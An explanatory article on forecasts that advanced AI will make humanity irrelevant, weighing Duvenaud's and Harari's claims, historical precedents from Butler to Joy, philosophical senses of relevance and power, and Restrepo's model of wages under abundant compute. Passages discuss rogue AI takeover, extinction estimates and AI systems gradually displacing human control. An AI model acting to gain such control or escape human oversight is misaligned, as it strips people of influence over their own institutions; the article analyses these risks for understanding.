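# Claims that advanced AI will make humanity irrelevant within decades, and what "relevance" means in them

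## What is claimed, and who has claimed it

Computer scientists, roboticists and historians have forecast that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will make humanity irrelevant, meaning that people will go on living but firms, governments, armies and audiences will be able to do without them. Some of these forecasters expect the change within ten or twenty years. They disagree about what people would lose. Some mean jobs, some political power, and some the ability to understand the systems that govern daily life.

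David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, made this claim in a 2025 essay for The Guardian, "Better at everything: how AI could make human beings irrelevant". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* summarises his view that AI laboratories are racing to prevent a rogue system from taking over while a quieter danger grows, that AI outcompetes people in every part of society. This could happen without any AI plotting against people. He describes companies that stop hiring because they expect better AI workers next year, and employees who spend more and more of the day accepting an AI assistant's suggestions. He expects the same in decision-making, creative work and friendship. He points to studies in which people could not tell AI-generated content from human work and rated AI doctors above human ones for bedside manner. Those studies compare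 performance on single tasks, but his forecast needs something close to a hospital that could run without doctors.

Duvenaud argues that people who lose their jobs lose more than an income. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global risks. He thinks governments have treated their people tolerably because they depended on them, and that AI will end this dependence. "Gradual Disempowerment", an earlier paper he co-wrote, makes this argument at length. He does not regard the outcome as fixed, and the essay ends with four proposals: track AI's influence, regulate it, strengthen people's ability to organise, and learn how to steer a civilisation.

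Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, fears instead that people will no longer understand the financial system that governs their lives. "In 10 years, we could be the cows," he said on the podcast The Rest Is Politics in September 2026, as reported by Plant Based News. In his comparison, a cow's life depends on stock exchanges and bond markets. If bond prices move and the company that owns the cow goes bankrupt, the cow dies, and nobody could explain to it why. Harari expects AI systems to build a financial system with mathematics too complex for any human brain, leaving people to live under it as cattle live under ours. He had used the comparison a month earlier in an interview with The Economist, which the Hindustan Times also carried, as *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*. In that interview, he said AI will soon understand the whole world economy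 in more detail than any person can, so people will trust it with more decisions, much as many already trust the bitcoin algorithm more than good bankers. He expects that they will then be unable to work out how or why it decides.

Harari hedges more than the headlines suggest. According to Mint's *Harari's warning*, his ten-year figure depends on the world continuing on its present AI path. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reports in *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial* that he told The Economist AI control was "not inevitable". The Polish channel TVN24 reports in *Jesteśmy krowami przyszłości* that he spoke of 10 or 20 years on a television programme in the autumn.

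Cows are an odd symbol of irrelevance, because farmers need them. But cows cannot refuse, bargain or understand the terms on which they live. Harari's comparison therefore describes creatures that have lost understanding and influence while staying useful, whereas Duvenaud describes people who are no longer useful. The cow also casts doubt on Duvenaud's maxim, since its usefulness has not kept it safe. Work protected people because they could withhold it, and because they understood their employers and rulers well enough to know when withholding it would hurt.

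Few people understand the bond market now, so Harari's warning has force only if someone, such as a regulator or central banker, now understands it well enough to act for everyone else, and if nobody could do so once AI ran it.

### Earlier versions

The comparison with livestock dates back to at least 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving far faster than plants or animals. He argued that people were building their own successors by giving machines a self-regulating power that would do for them what intellect had done for mankind. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

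In Butler's letter, humans lose the role of ruler but keep that of worker. Machines would treat people kindly, he reasoned, because they needed people to build, feed, repair and scrap them. He thought machines would suffer at least as badly from the death of mankind as people would from the death of every animal in Great Britain. This dependence would last until machines could reproduce, which Butler thought was very remote, although he noted that machinery already helped to make machinery. Modern forecasts start from the point where the dependence ends. Butler was not reassured enough by it, and he called for the immediate destruction of every machine. He added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

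Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, similarly wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early arguments.

The statistician I. J. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is the source of a much-repeated argument that machines would replace human inventors. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people would need to make,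 provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early. Three years before, however, Good (1962) had listed some of the drawbacks in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Human scientists "might have to take a back seat". Cheap robots would put people out of work, and the machines would have to give political and economic advice to make up for the trouble their existence caused. People would still give the robots orders, and Good wanted the United Nations to control a single central machine.

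By 2000 the tone had become more pessimistic. Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in the magazine Wired (Joy, 2000). The essay centers on a passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy quotes it at length before revealing that it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called the crimes murderous but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning.

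Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people, and considered two cases. In the first, people let the machines decide. They accept more and more machine decisions because these give better results, though nobody hands over power and no machine seizes it. Eventually the system becomes too complex for people to run, and they cannot switch it off because they depend on it to live. In the second, people keep control, but only a tiny elite holds it. Since nobody's labour is necessary, the masses become "superfluous, a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite might kill them. A humane one might lower the birth rate until they died out, or might feed them, supply wholesome hobbies and treat the discontented as patients, which Kaczynski compared to the life of domestic animals. In both cases people are no longer needed as workers, and only the elite in the second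 case still makes decisions.

Joy found a more economic version in the work of Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford the prices. People would then have lost their place as buyers. He thought governments could avoid this, at least for a time, by taxing the robot industries and supporting people "in high style". Joy's own greatest fear was self-replication, in which engineered organisms, tiny machines or robots copy themselves beyond anyone's control. Much of his essay concerns catastrophe rather than uselessness, despite its title.

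Harari (2017) gave the idea its best-known name in the following decade with *The rise of the useless class*, which asked what to do with "superfluous people" once algorithms without consciousness do almost everything better than humans. Industrialisation had created a working class, and AI might create an unworking one, made up of people who, in the words TED published, were "devoid of any economic, political or even artistic value". They would lose their roles as workers, citizens and artists all at once. Harari acknowledged that people had long feared machines would cause mass unemployment, and that this had never happened because new occupations replaced old ones and people always remained better at something. He replied that no law of nature guarantees this will continue. That is correct, but it shows only that a break with the past is possible and gives no reason to expect one.

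Harari had also heard the hopeful suggestion that people without work could play football, travel and read poetry. According to *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class* (Smith, 2016), an account of one of his talks, he answered that people who lose economic power also lose political power. Much of the argument depends on that inference, which Duvenaud also makes. In 2026, Harari relies on it less. The cows in his analogy lose control because they cannot understand what is happening, whether or not they have an economic use.

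### Extinction and the seizure of power

Headlines often combine the claim that AI will make humanity irrelevant with the forecast that it will kill everyone. Plant Based News placed Harari's remark next to a statement by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. But Harari had been talking about AIs that are "not evil" and do not try to destroy anybody. Another related forecast is that a few people will use AI to seize power over the rest. That requires somebody who wants to rule, whereas Duvenaud's version of irrelevance requires only that employers, officials and customers each pick the better service.

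If every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, there would be no danger of a rogue system. But this would not prevent humanity from becoming irrelevant, because owners could still ask their systems to do the work of their employees.

Irrelevance could still come before either catastrophe and make it easier to bring about. Butler's machines could not safely kill the mechanics they depended on. An AI system that relied on people for electricity, chips and repairs would likewise destroy itself by killing them, but robots able to do those jobs would remove that obstacle. A dictator faces a similar limit because soldiers, police and clerks can refuse orders, and replacing them with machines would remove it. Kaczynski's ruthless elite kills the masses only once it no longer needs them.

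Humanity could also become irrelevant without mass death or tyranny. Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the change would probably look very good for the average person in the short run, as most goods and services got cheaper and services improved, and that things might stay fairly good for a long time. Either catastrophe could also happen without making humans irrelevant. One of the engineered plagues Joy describes could kill a population that was still fully employed, and a junta could use AI surveillance to rule an economy that still ran on human labour. Evidence for any one of these forecasts is therefore weak evidence for the others.

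### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI able to do all the economically valuable work that people do, including plumbing and nursing as well as accountancy. Good's ultraintelligent machine, by contrast, surpasses people at every intellectual activity but might not be able to do physical work such as plumbing, at least until it had designed a robot to do it.

Compute is the computing capacity available to run AI systems. In economic models, it is a factor of production, like labour, land or machinery. Firms can add to it by building more chips and data centres, whereas a new worker takes about two decades to grow up.

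The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. If an economy produces 100 units of income and workers receive 60, the labour share is 60 per cent. If AI then raises income to 1,000 and workers' pay doubles to 120, the labour share falls to 12 per cent, even though every worker can buy twice as much. Forecasts of irrelevance often fail to distinguish a collapse in the labour share from a collapse in wages.

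As for the wage, under competition it tends towards the value of what one more worker adds to output. Take a bakery with ten bakers, where an eleventh would bring in an extra £120 a day after the cost of flour. The owner gains by hiring at any wage below £120 and loses by hiring above it. If bakers earn only £90, bakeries want more of them and bid against one another, which pushes the wage up. Meanwhile each additional baker has less oven space to work with and adds less than the last. Hiring stops where the two amounts meet. In symbols,

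w = p × MPL,

where w is the wage, p the price of the product and MPL the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more worker. An employer with no rivals can pay less than this, and a union may win more, but the formula explains why pay depends on what an extra person adds and not on how hard or how worthwhile the work is. AI can shift that amount in either direction. An oven that lets each baker produce more may raise it, while a machine that bakes unaided may cut it to almost nothing.

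### The argument as a chain

Put together from Duvenaud, Harari and their predecessors, the full claim has six parts:

1. AI can do the work that people do.
2. Firms, governments and audiences use it instead of people.
3. Institutions stop depending on people's work and cooperation.
4. People lose influence over what institutions do.
5. Institutions neglect people's interests.
6. All of this happens within decades.

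Each of these claims can be false even if the ones before it are true. On capability, Good allowed that machine intelligence might hit a ceiling, leaving machines that were merely "fantastically useful" for information retrieval and routine work, but he thought this unlikely.

Capable machines may also go unused. The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to transform much of the economy, but he thinks it is badly wrong to say this could happen within a year or two, because people have to do the rebuilding and they are slow. Brown and Duguid, replying to Joy, recalled futurists of the 1950s who promised every house a nuclear power plant when engineers had barely finished planning industrial ones. Such delays postpone the replacement of people, but preventing it would take something more durable, such as a law or a lasting preference for human service.

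People might still be needed after AI replaces them at work, because a firm that dismisses its whole staff may still need customers, and a state may still need people's taxes or consent. They might keep some influence even when they are no longer needed, as retired people in democracies do little paid work but still vote. People can also lose influence while they are still needed. Antena 3 reports that Harari described a military case to The Economist in which the army still needs a soldier to pull the trigger, but the soldier decides less and less as AI increasingly selects the targets.

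The claim's defenders are least sure about the part that predicts neglect. Butler's domesticated humans live better than wild ones. Moravec thought taxes could keep people comfortable "perhaps for a long while". Duvenaud told Wiblin that he had no decisive argument against people collecting a small income from the machine economy forever. He worries about how exposed they would be, like a useless head of state presiding over an economy nobody understands. He thinks the officials and machines in charge might come to see other beings as more deserving, and he suggested to 80,000 Hours that the resources which sustain one "legacy human" might instead run millions of more sympathetic virtual minds. This is a reason to fear neglect, but it does not show that neglect would follow.

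The timing is a separate claim, because the other steps in the argument could be correct and still take centuries. Butler expected machine supremacy "in the course of ages", Good guessed 1978, and Joy thought an intelligent robot possible by 2030.

A long chain is also less probable than any one of its parts. If, for illustration, each of the six parts had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have a chance of about 26 per cent (0.8^6). But if a later part failed, the earlier losses would remain. People who kept their votes and a generous income would still have lost their work.

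## Relevant to whom, and for what

Whether people are relevant depends on which people are meant, to whom or what they are relevant, and for what purpose. A woman who has lost her job, for example, is irrelevant to her old employer but still relevant to her family. Forecasts of human irrelevance usually leave at least one of these three things unspecified, so two readers can agree with the same forecast but take it to mean different things.

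The philosopher Guy Kahane argues in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* (2021) that importance, too, depends on the context. A slip of the tongue that offends a client may matter a great deal to one career but not to the history of the country. Importance also depends on what else is around. Kahane argues that the playwright Ben Jonson would have been far more important if Shakespeare had died very young, even if Jonson's own influence had stayed the same. The arrival of AI could likewise make people less important to an activity even if they got no worse at it.

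Kahane distinguishes genuine importance from a merely descriptive kind. A cogwheel is descriptively important to a clock, but this gives people a reason to care about the cogwheel only if they already want the clock to run. Genuine importance, in his view, depends on how much difference a thing makes to intrinsic value, the value something has in itself and not for its uses. "Humans will be irrelevant to the economy" is a claim about descriptive importance, so it could be true without settling how much people matter.

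Relevance to a system also differs from relevance to a person. Harry Frankfurt's *The importance of what we care about* (1982), in a passage quoted in The Stanford Daily's *What matters, and why?* (2019), distinguishes things that are important to a person whether or not the person cares about them from things that become important because the person cares. Frankfurt later traced both back to caring, so that nothing would be important to a person who cared about nothing. A review of his book *The Reasons of Love* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of background radiation, which is important to many people who have never heard of it. Frankfurt's answer is that such things matter to people only through something they do care about, presumably their health in this case.

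An economy cares about nothing, so on Frankfurt's view people have been useful in it but never important to it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Duvenaud co-wrote, describes the farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas who supply a cup of coffee. They matter to the woman drinking it because they supply her coffee, while her brother matters because she cares about him. Machines that grew and served better coffee would end her reliance on the farmers and baristas, but her brother would matter no less to her unless machines also began to compete for her affection.

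### Two forecasts with the blanks filled

The blogger Ben Werdmuller (2026), in *AI will be able to defeat you, personally, very soon*, quotes a forecast by Tao Lin, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, that "pretty much all humans on Earth will become unemployable". This could mean that a typical adult will find no employer willing to pay a living wage for any job, or that the world economy would produce just as much without any human workers.

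Either version of Lin's forecast could be true while the other is false. If all production came to depend on 10,000 people who inspect reactors and chip factories, and nobody else could find work, the typical adult would be unemployable, but the economy would collapse without human workers. If machines could do every job, but the law required a human teacher in every classroom and a human judge in every court, millions of people would have jobs even though output would not fall if machines replaced them.

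Werdmuller objects that Lin's view reduces human effort to measures of productivity. That is a good reply to anyone who infers from "unemployable" that people are worthless, but the sentence about employment does not imply that. Werdmuller addresses employment more directly in arguing that AI can take a person's job without doing it better, as long as it is good enough and cheap enough for someone to profit from the change. A worker can therefore become irrelevant to an employer while still doing the job better than the machine.

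In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) makes a different claim, that "humanity's destiny is (mostly) out of our hands". He draws an analogy with pets. People generally keep animals that are smaller and weaker than themselves, which they can restrain if they have to, and until now nobody has had to apply the same caution to intelligence. In a world where a dozen executives and generals decide what AI does, Smith's claim is true if "our hands" means those of ordinary citizens, but false if it means those of any humans at all.

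Neither forecast implies the other. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) argues that a future AI would have no need to get rid of people because they are so useful to it. Such servants would have plenty of work but little say, so Smith would be right and Lin wrong. The reverse would be true if people did no work but, as shareholders, voted on everything the AI companies did.

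### Five senses and their tests

Lin's forecast is about being needed. A firm, an army or an economy needs people if it would do worse by its own goals without them. The test compares its success in the two cases:

need = success with the people − success without them.

How relevant a group of workers is depends on how long the system has had to adjust to their absence. If all of a newspaper's reporters left tonight, it would have little to print tomorrow, but a year later, with suitable software, it might be doing as well as before. Reporters who went on strike would therefore have a lot of leverage at first, but would lose it as the newspaper recovered.

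Smith's forecast is about having influence, which the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), offered a way to measure. (He used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably.) His intuitive idea was that one person has power over another to the extent that he can get the other to do something the other would not otherwise do. One of his examples is a student called Jones. If Dahl merely asks him to read a certain book over the holidays, the chance that he will read it is 1 in 100, the same as if Dahl had not mentioned it. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100. The amount of power is the difference between the two probabilities:

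M = p₁ − p₂ = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98,

where p₁ is the chance of the response if the powerful person acts and p₂ the chance if he does not. When the two are equal, M is zero and there is no power.

The same subtraction works for a whole population if what people want takes the place of what Dahl does:

influence = P(outcome, if people want it) − P(outcome, if they do not).

Suppose a parliament would ban machine judges with probability 0.7 if most citizens wanted a ban, and 0.3 if most did not. The citizens' influence on that question is the difference, 0.4. If the probability were 0.7 either way, their influence would be zero, although people who wanted a ban would still have a 70 per cent chance of getting one. Dahl imagines a man on a street corner who commands every driver to keep to the right. The drivers all do so, but he has no power over them because they would have kept right anyway.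 Similarly, a public that wanted cheap electricity, and got it from AI planners who would have supplied it anyway, would have had no influence on that outcome.

A record of getting one's way is poor evidence of influence. Dahl, who had helped rank American senators by their votes, saw that his ranking would put first a "chameleon" who always guessed how the majority would vote and voted with it. Measuring public influence by how well policy matches public opinion has the same problem, because opinion may have followed policy.

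Steven Lukes takes the worry further in *Power* (2005, first published in 1974), where he distinguishes three views of power. On the one-dimensional view, which he finds in Dahl's work on city politics, researchers look at who wins when people openly disagree. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz's two-dimensional view adds the power to keep an issue from coming up for decision. Lukes's own three-dimensional view adds the power to shape what people want, so that they never object. He thinks this is the most effective use of power, and that control of information, the mass media and upbringing can achieve it without anything as total as *Brave New World*.

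A country that replaces its judges with machines could illustrate all three. Citizens who want human judges might lose a referendum. They might never get a referendum, because no party will raise the matter. Or they might not want human judges, because everything they have read on the subject came from systems that the vendor controls. In the last case the influence test overstates the citizens' influence. They would get human judges if they wanted them, but the vendor has shaped what they want. To find who has influence, one has to ask what people would want if the vendor had not shaped their information. The vendor need not have planned this. *Three-Dimensional Power* (Dowding, 2006), a discussion of Lukes's book, distinguishes people who dominate others knowingly from people who do so without realising it.

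Being served means that outcomes are good for people, whether or not they are needed or have any influence. Judging this requires knowing what people's interests are. Lukes denies that these are whatever people say they want, because people may lack grievances only because they can imagine no alternative, so on his view a satisfaction survey would not settle the matter. He holds that claims about people's real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute, though he also thinks that any use of the concept of power involves value judgements. Kulveit and colleagues mention a future in which virtual worlds full of AI characters and drugs that easily induce pleasant states of mind are abundant, while some necessities become unavailable. People there might say they were content, but that alone would not show that the economy served them.

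A person is esteemed when others value their contribution or company. We can find out whether someone is esteemed by asking those others, and their answer need not depend on usefulness. Neighbours may love a choir that a recording could replace, and forget the engineer who keeps their water clean. In *Importance, Fame, And Death*, Kahane argues that importance and fame can be genuine personal goods if they meet certain conditions. Applause for work that a machine had done would not satisfy the wish for one's life to matter, which he thinks calls for importance that comes from a positive impact and reflects one's own agency.

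Moral standing means that a being's interests count for their own sake. One test is whether harming the being would still be wrong if nobody else lost anything by it. Most people would say that harming an orphaned baby would be. The philosopher David Benatar suggested that Kahane's argument about humanity's importance might really be about moral status, but Kahane rejected that reading. On his account, humanity's importance depends on what other valuable things exist. A baby's claim not to be hurt, by contrast, does not weaken when another baby is born. AI could not remove people's moral standing by outperforming them, though institutions that no longer depended on people might ignore that standing with less harm to themselves.

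### Cases in which the senses come apart

| Case | Needed | Influence | Served | Esteemed | Moral standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy cow, on a farm | Yes | Almost none | Partly: fed and housed, then slaughtered | Seldom | Yes, if animals' interests count |
| Infant, in a family | No | Over food and comfort only | Yes, in a good home | Yes, for its company | Yes |
| Majority shareholder with no job, in a company | Not for work | Yes | Usually | Varies | Yes |
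| Ceremonial monarch, in a government | The office may be, the person is not | Almost none | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Pensioner, in a state | Seldom by the treasury, often by family | As one voter among many | Depends on the pension | Varies | Yes |

An infant is the reverse of Harari's cow, because its parents get up at night to feed it even though the household would run more smoothly without it. It also has some influence, since crying brings milk, but only over a narrow range of outcomes. Dahl thought that "A has power over B" is not very informative without the range of outcomes A can influence, how much power A has, what that power rests on and how A uses it.

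A majority shareholder can replace a company's board without working there. The company may have needed her money when it first sold its shares, but if she died tomorrow, her heirs would inherit her shares and production would continue. Her influence comes from the votes the law attaches to those shares and doesn't depend on the company needing her.

In another of Dahl's examples, a company president's officials comply at once whenever he announces a policy, but every policy first came to him from the head of the sales department. A monarch who signs every bill that parliament passes resembles this president. A minister who approved whatever an AI system drafted would be in the same position, even if the law required the minister's signature.

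Whether a pensioner is relevant depends on to whom and for what. She may cost the treasury money and also be the only person who can collect her grandchildren from school. Pensioners as a group may decide many elections, although her own vote almost never decides one.

Someone can be relevant in some of these five senses and not in others. The cases suggest that people with influence usually have their interests served, because they push outcomes their own way. Smokers are an exception. They get the cigarettes they want and many die of them, after what Kulveit and colleagues describe as a decades-long campaign by the tobacco industry to shape both policy and attitudes.

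However, the human cases have a weakness as evidence about AI, because each person who lacks something lives among others who have it. The infant has parents who hold jobs and vote. The pensioner's vote matters because officials count it honestly, and the shareholder's because courts would enforce it. The table shows that one person can be served without being needed, but not that everyone could be, for generations, with no needed people to protect them.

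### One person, most people or the species

Nearly every individual is already irrelevant at a large enough scale. World output, for example, would hardly change if any one worker vanished. Kahane similarly says that few people are candidates for importance even nationally, let alone cosmically. A forecast of irrelevance is new information only if it applies to people collectively, but such forecasts often get their emotional force from addressing the reader as "you".

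Most people could become irrelevant while a few remained relevant. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use AI assistants, expects people to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with autonomous AI agents. In the earlier stage, a translator would lose her job to another translator with better software, and translators would still be needed, but in smaller numbers. The paper also distinguishes the "situational" disempowerment of individual users from the structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In the situational kind, a user may come away from a conversation with a distorted picture of reality, or with value judgements that are not authentically her own. This is close to Lukes's third dimension of power, applied to an individual user. The paper does not count deference as disempowerment in itself, so a patient who accepts a correct diagnosis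 from an AI has not necessarily been disempowered.

The relevance of humanity as a species depends on what it is compared with. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) defines human disempowerment as the loss of people's current autonomy and dominance over other beings and the environment. Dominance is a matter of rank, so a species can lose it and still control its own affairs. For example, people who freely chose to give up their dominance over animals would, by this definition, have disempowered themselves in one respect, even though they got what they wanted.

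Kahane argues that if nothing outside the Earth has intrinsic value, life on Earth makes all the difference to the value of the universe and is as important as anything can be. If only sentient beings, those able to feel, have intrinsic value, as is widely assumed, then machines that felt nothing would not reduce human importance in this sense, however much they achieved, but billions of sentient machines would reduce it even if every person's life went on exactly as before. This kind of importance has little to do with wages or votes.

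### Share and level

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment from relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks. In the economy, people might live comfortably on investments or state payments while AI systems made a growing proportion of the decisions. In the state, crime might fall and public services improve, and people would still vote, but politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. For culture, the paper draws a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have used modern tools to make more elaborate traditional work and spread it more widely, though their cultures remain marginal within modern states.

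In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs. They might be priced out of land and energy, as in Moravec's free market, or lose basic freedoms to a state that treats them as a nuisance. They would become "functionally irrelevant" to producing culture and would also stop benefiting from it.

People can ignore their shrinking share of the economy unless they have to bid against the rest of it for something scarce, in which case their relative loss could become an absolute one. Suppose again that workers' pay doubles while the economy grows tenfold, but that a household used to spend half its income on land, and the price of land rises as fast as the economy. The same plot now costs five times the household's old income, but the household earns only twice that income, so it can no longer afford the plot.

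The two terms cover different senses of relevance, which makes "relative" and "absolute" slightly misleading names. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence over a system that still serves them. Absolute disempowerment means the system has also stopped serving them. Kulveit and colleagues regard even the relative kind as an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its chosen ends. Someone who cared only about being served would see no loss in it until the benefits stopped.

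Influence can also be measured as a share or a level. If AI systems built factories on the Moon and ran them without consulting anyone, the human share of all economic decisions would fall, but people might still decide everything on Earth that they decided before. No one can say that humanity has lost "half its influence" without giving more detail. Dahl asked whether he had more power than the New Haven police. He could get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the police could stop about half of those who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought the question could be answered only if one was willing to treat the two relationships as comparable, because no valid scale combines the range of actions, the number of people affected and the change in the probability of those actions.

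One measure that Kulveit and colleagues propose, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, would not show whether people could still overrule the AI. A taxi passenger makes none of the steering decisions but still determines where the car goes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, deny that delegation alone amounts to disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They define permanent disempowerment as losing for good both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to restore it, possibly amid continued prosperity.

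### One more person or everyone together

Workers may earn very little even if the economy could not function without them as a group, because competitive wages depend on how much one more worker adds. For example, a ferry that needs four people to sail may have a crew of six. It can still sail if one of them leaves, so the sixth person adds nothing, but it can't sail if they all leave.

Each worker can be useful, given the others, even when the workers as a group hold the system back. On roads built for human drivers, with signs and traffic lights, one more van driver may be well worth hiring. But if all the drivers left and engineers rebuilt the roads for machines alone, deliveries might be faster. Evidence that firms still gain from hiring people therefore does not settle whether the economy needs people.

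When people are needed only as a group, their influence depends on whether they can withdraw together. The political theorist Hannah Arendt, whom Lukes discusses, thought of power as the ability to act in concert, which belongs to a group and lasts only while the group holds together. Lukes objects that this defines away the power some people hold over others. Her account would be a poor description of the ferry's owner, but it fits the crew. If the six sailors each bargain alone, they have no leverage, because the ferry can sail without any one of them. If three of them refuse to board, it cannot leave unless the owner has found a machine that can do the work.

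## How human work could lose its economic value

AI could lower wages by giving employers another way to get the same work done, which would reduce how much one more worker adds to output. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out where this would lead in the long run. He assumes that somebody will develop AGI and that compute will grow without limit, but he doesn't say when either will happen. His results describe what would follow from AGI and are not evidence that it will arrive.

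### People and compute as substitutes

For each kind of work, such as driving lorries or auditing accounts, Restrepo writes

X = L + Q / α,

where X is the amount of work done, L the human labour that goes into it, Q the compute, and α the compute it takes to do what one person does in the same time. If α is 50 units, then 20 people and 500 units of compute together do the work of 30 people. For work that nobody knows how to automate, α is infinite and compute contributes nothing. AGI, for Restrepo, is the state of knowledge in which every α is finite.

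A finite α can still be so large that automation isn't worthwhile. Restrepo applies this to jobs that seem to need a human touch. A machine therapist may lack something that patients value, but he thinks enough compute could make up for it, for instance by giving each patient the equivalent of a tireless team of the world's best therapists. He therefore models the missing human touch as a higher α. In *Discussion*, a response to his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this works for professional sport, where the audience pays to see people struggle and win.

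They do not think the objection is serious for the model as a whole. Footballers would keep their jobs, but output could still grow without limit if the tasks machines could do were enough to sustain growth by themselves.

### Why machines would take over the essential work

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. He calls all other work supplementary. He suggests that producing energy and food, moving goods, doing science and keeping order are bottlenecks, and that crafts, hospitality, customer support, judging court cases and academic economics may be supplementary. Which work belongs in which group depends on what people in the future want.

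Suppose only people maintain the power grid, while machines do everything else. The number of engineers is roughly fixed, but the rest of the economy grows with compute and needs more and more electricity. An extra hour of maintenance becomes more valuable, so engineers' wages rise. Eventually wages reach the cost of the compute that could do the same job, and power companies start using machines. The same happens to all work that would otherwise hold back growth. Pottery may remain human work, because the economy can grow enormously without one more pot ever becoming valuable enough to justify using a machine to make it.

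Engineers can go on working alongside the machines, but their pay now has a ceiling:

w ≤ A × α,

where A is what a unit of compute could produce elsewhere. If bookkeeping takes five units of compute and each unit rents for £4 an hour, no firm will pay a bookkeeper more than £20 an hour. Competition would also keep her pay from falling below £20, because hiring her frees compute worth that much. People who can do several jobs earn most in the one that would take the most compute to replace. The potter earns less than her own ceiling, since otherwise somebody would automate pottery. Restrepo's explanation is that there are already enough people to do such work, which keeps it too cheap to be worth automating.

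Once machines do some of the work in every bottleneck, output grows in step with compute, but the value of human work stays under its ceiling. The labour share is therefore at most

H / (Q + H),

where Q is now the economy's total compute and H is the compute it would take to replace everybody's work. When Q equals H, the labour share is at most a half. After ten more doublings of Q it is below 0.1 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero.

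An invented example shows what can happen to wages as compute takes over human work. A country of 100 workers produces only deliveries, and its output is √(driving × loading). At first it has no compute, so 50 people drive and 50 load. Then it acquires compute that can do the work of 10,000 drivers but cannot load, so all 100 people load. Finally, the compute becomes able to load as well.

| Stage | Output | Wage per worker | Labour share |
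|---|---|---|---|
| No compute | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Compute drives, people load | 1,000 | 5 | 50% |
| Compute can do both | 5,050 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Compute can do both, and there is 100 times as much | 500,050 | 0.5 | 0.01% |

Wages rise tenfold while loading is a bottleneck and only people can do it. They fall by nine-tenths once that is no longer true, even though no one has become worse at loading and the country is five times richer.

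### How much compute it would take

Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, all the world's hardware equals between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Eight billion brains would perform 8 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁷ operations a second, so compute would have to double about 16 to 23 times to match them. When he discusses the labour share, Restrepo also allows for a brain of only 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would reduce the number of doublings to 13. He cites an estimate that capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make the human contribution negligible whichever figure is right.

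His figure for present capacity is out of date. It comes from AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), a rough calculation that gave about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia model. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated peak, so the total is roughly 3 × 10²², which leaves 11 to 18 doublings.

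Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, those doublings would take seven to eleven years. But spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that compute can keep growing this fast unless AI starts to speed up the whole economy.

However, matching brains in raw operations would not show that machines could replace workers at a price employers would pay. An H100 has sold for about $25,000 on average, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The chips needed to match one brain would therefore cost $125,000 if a brain does 10¹⁶ operations a second, but $12.5 million if it does 10¹⁸.

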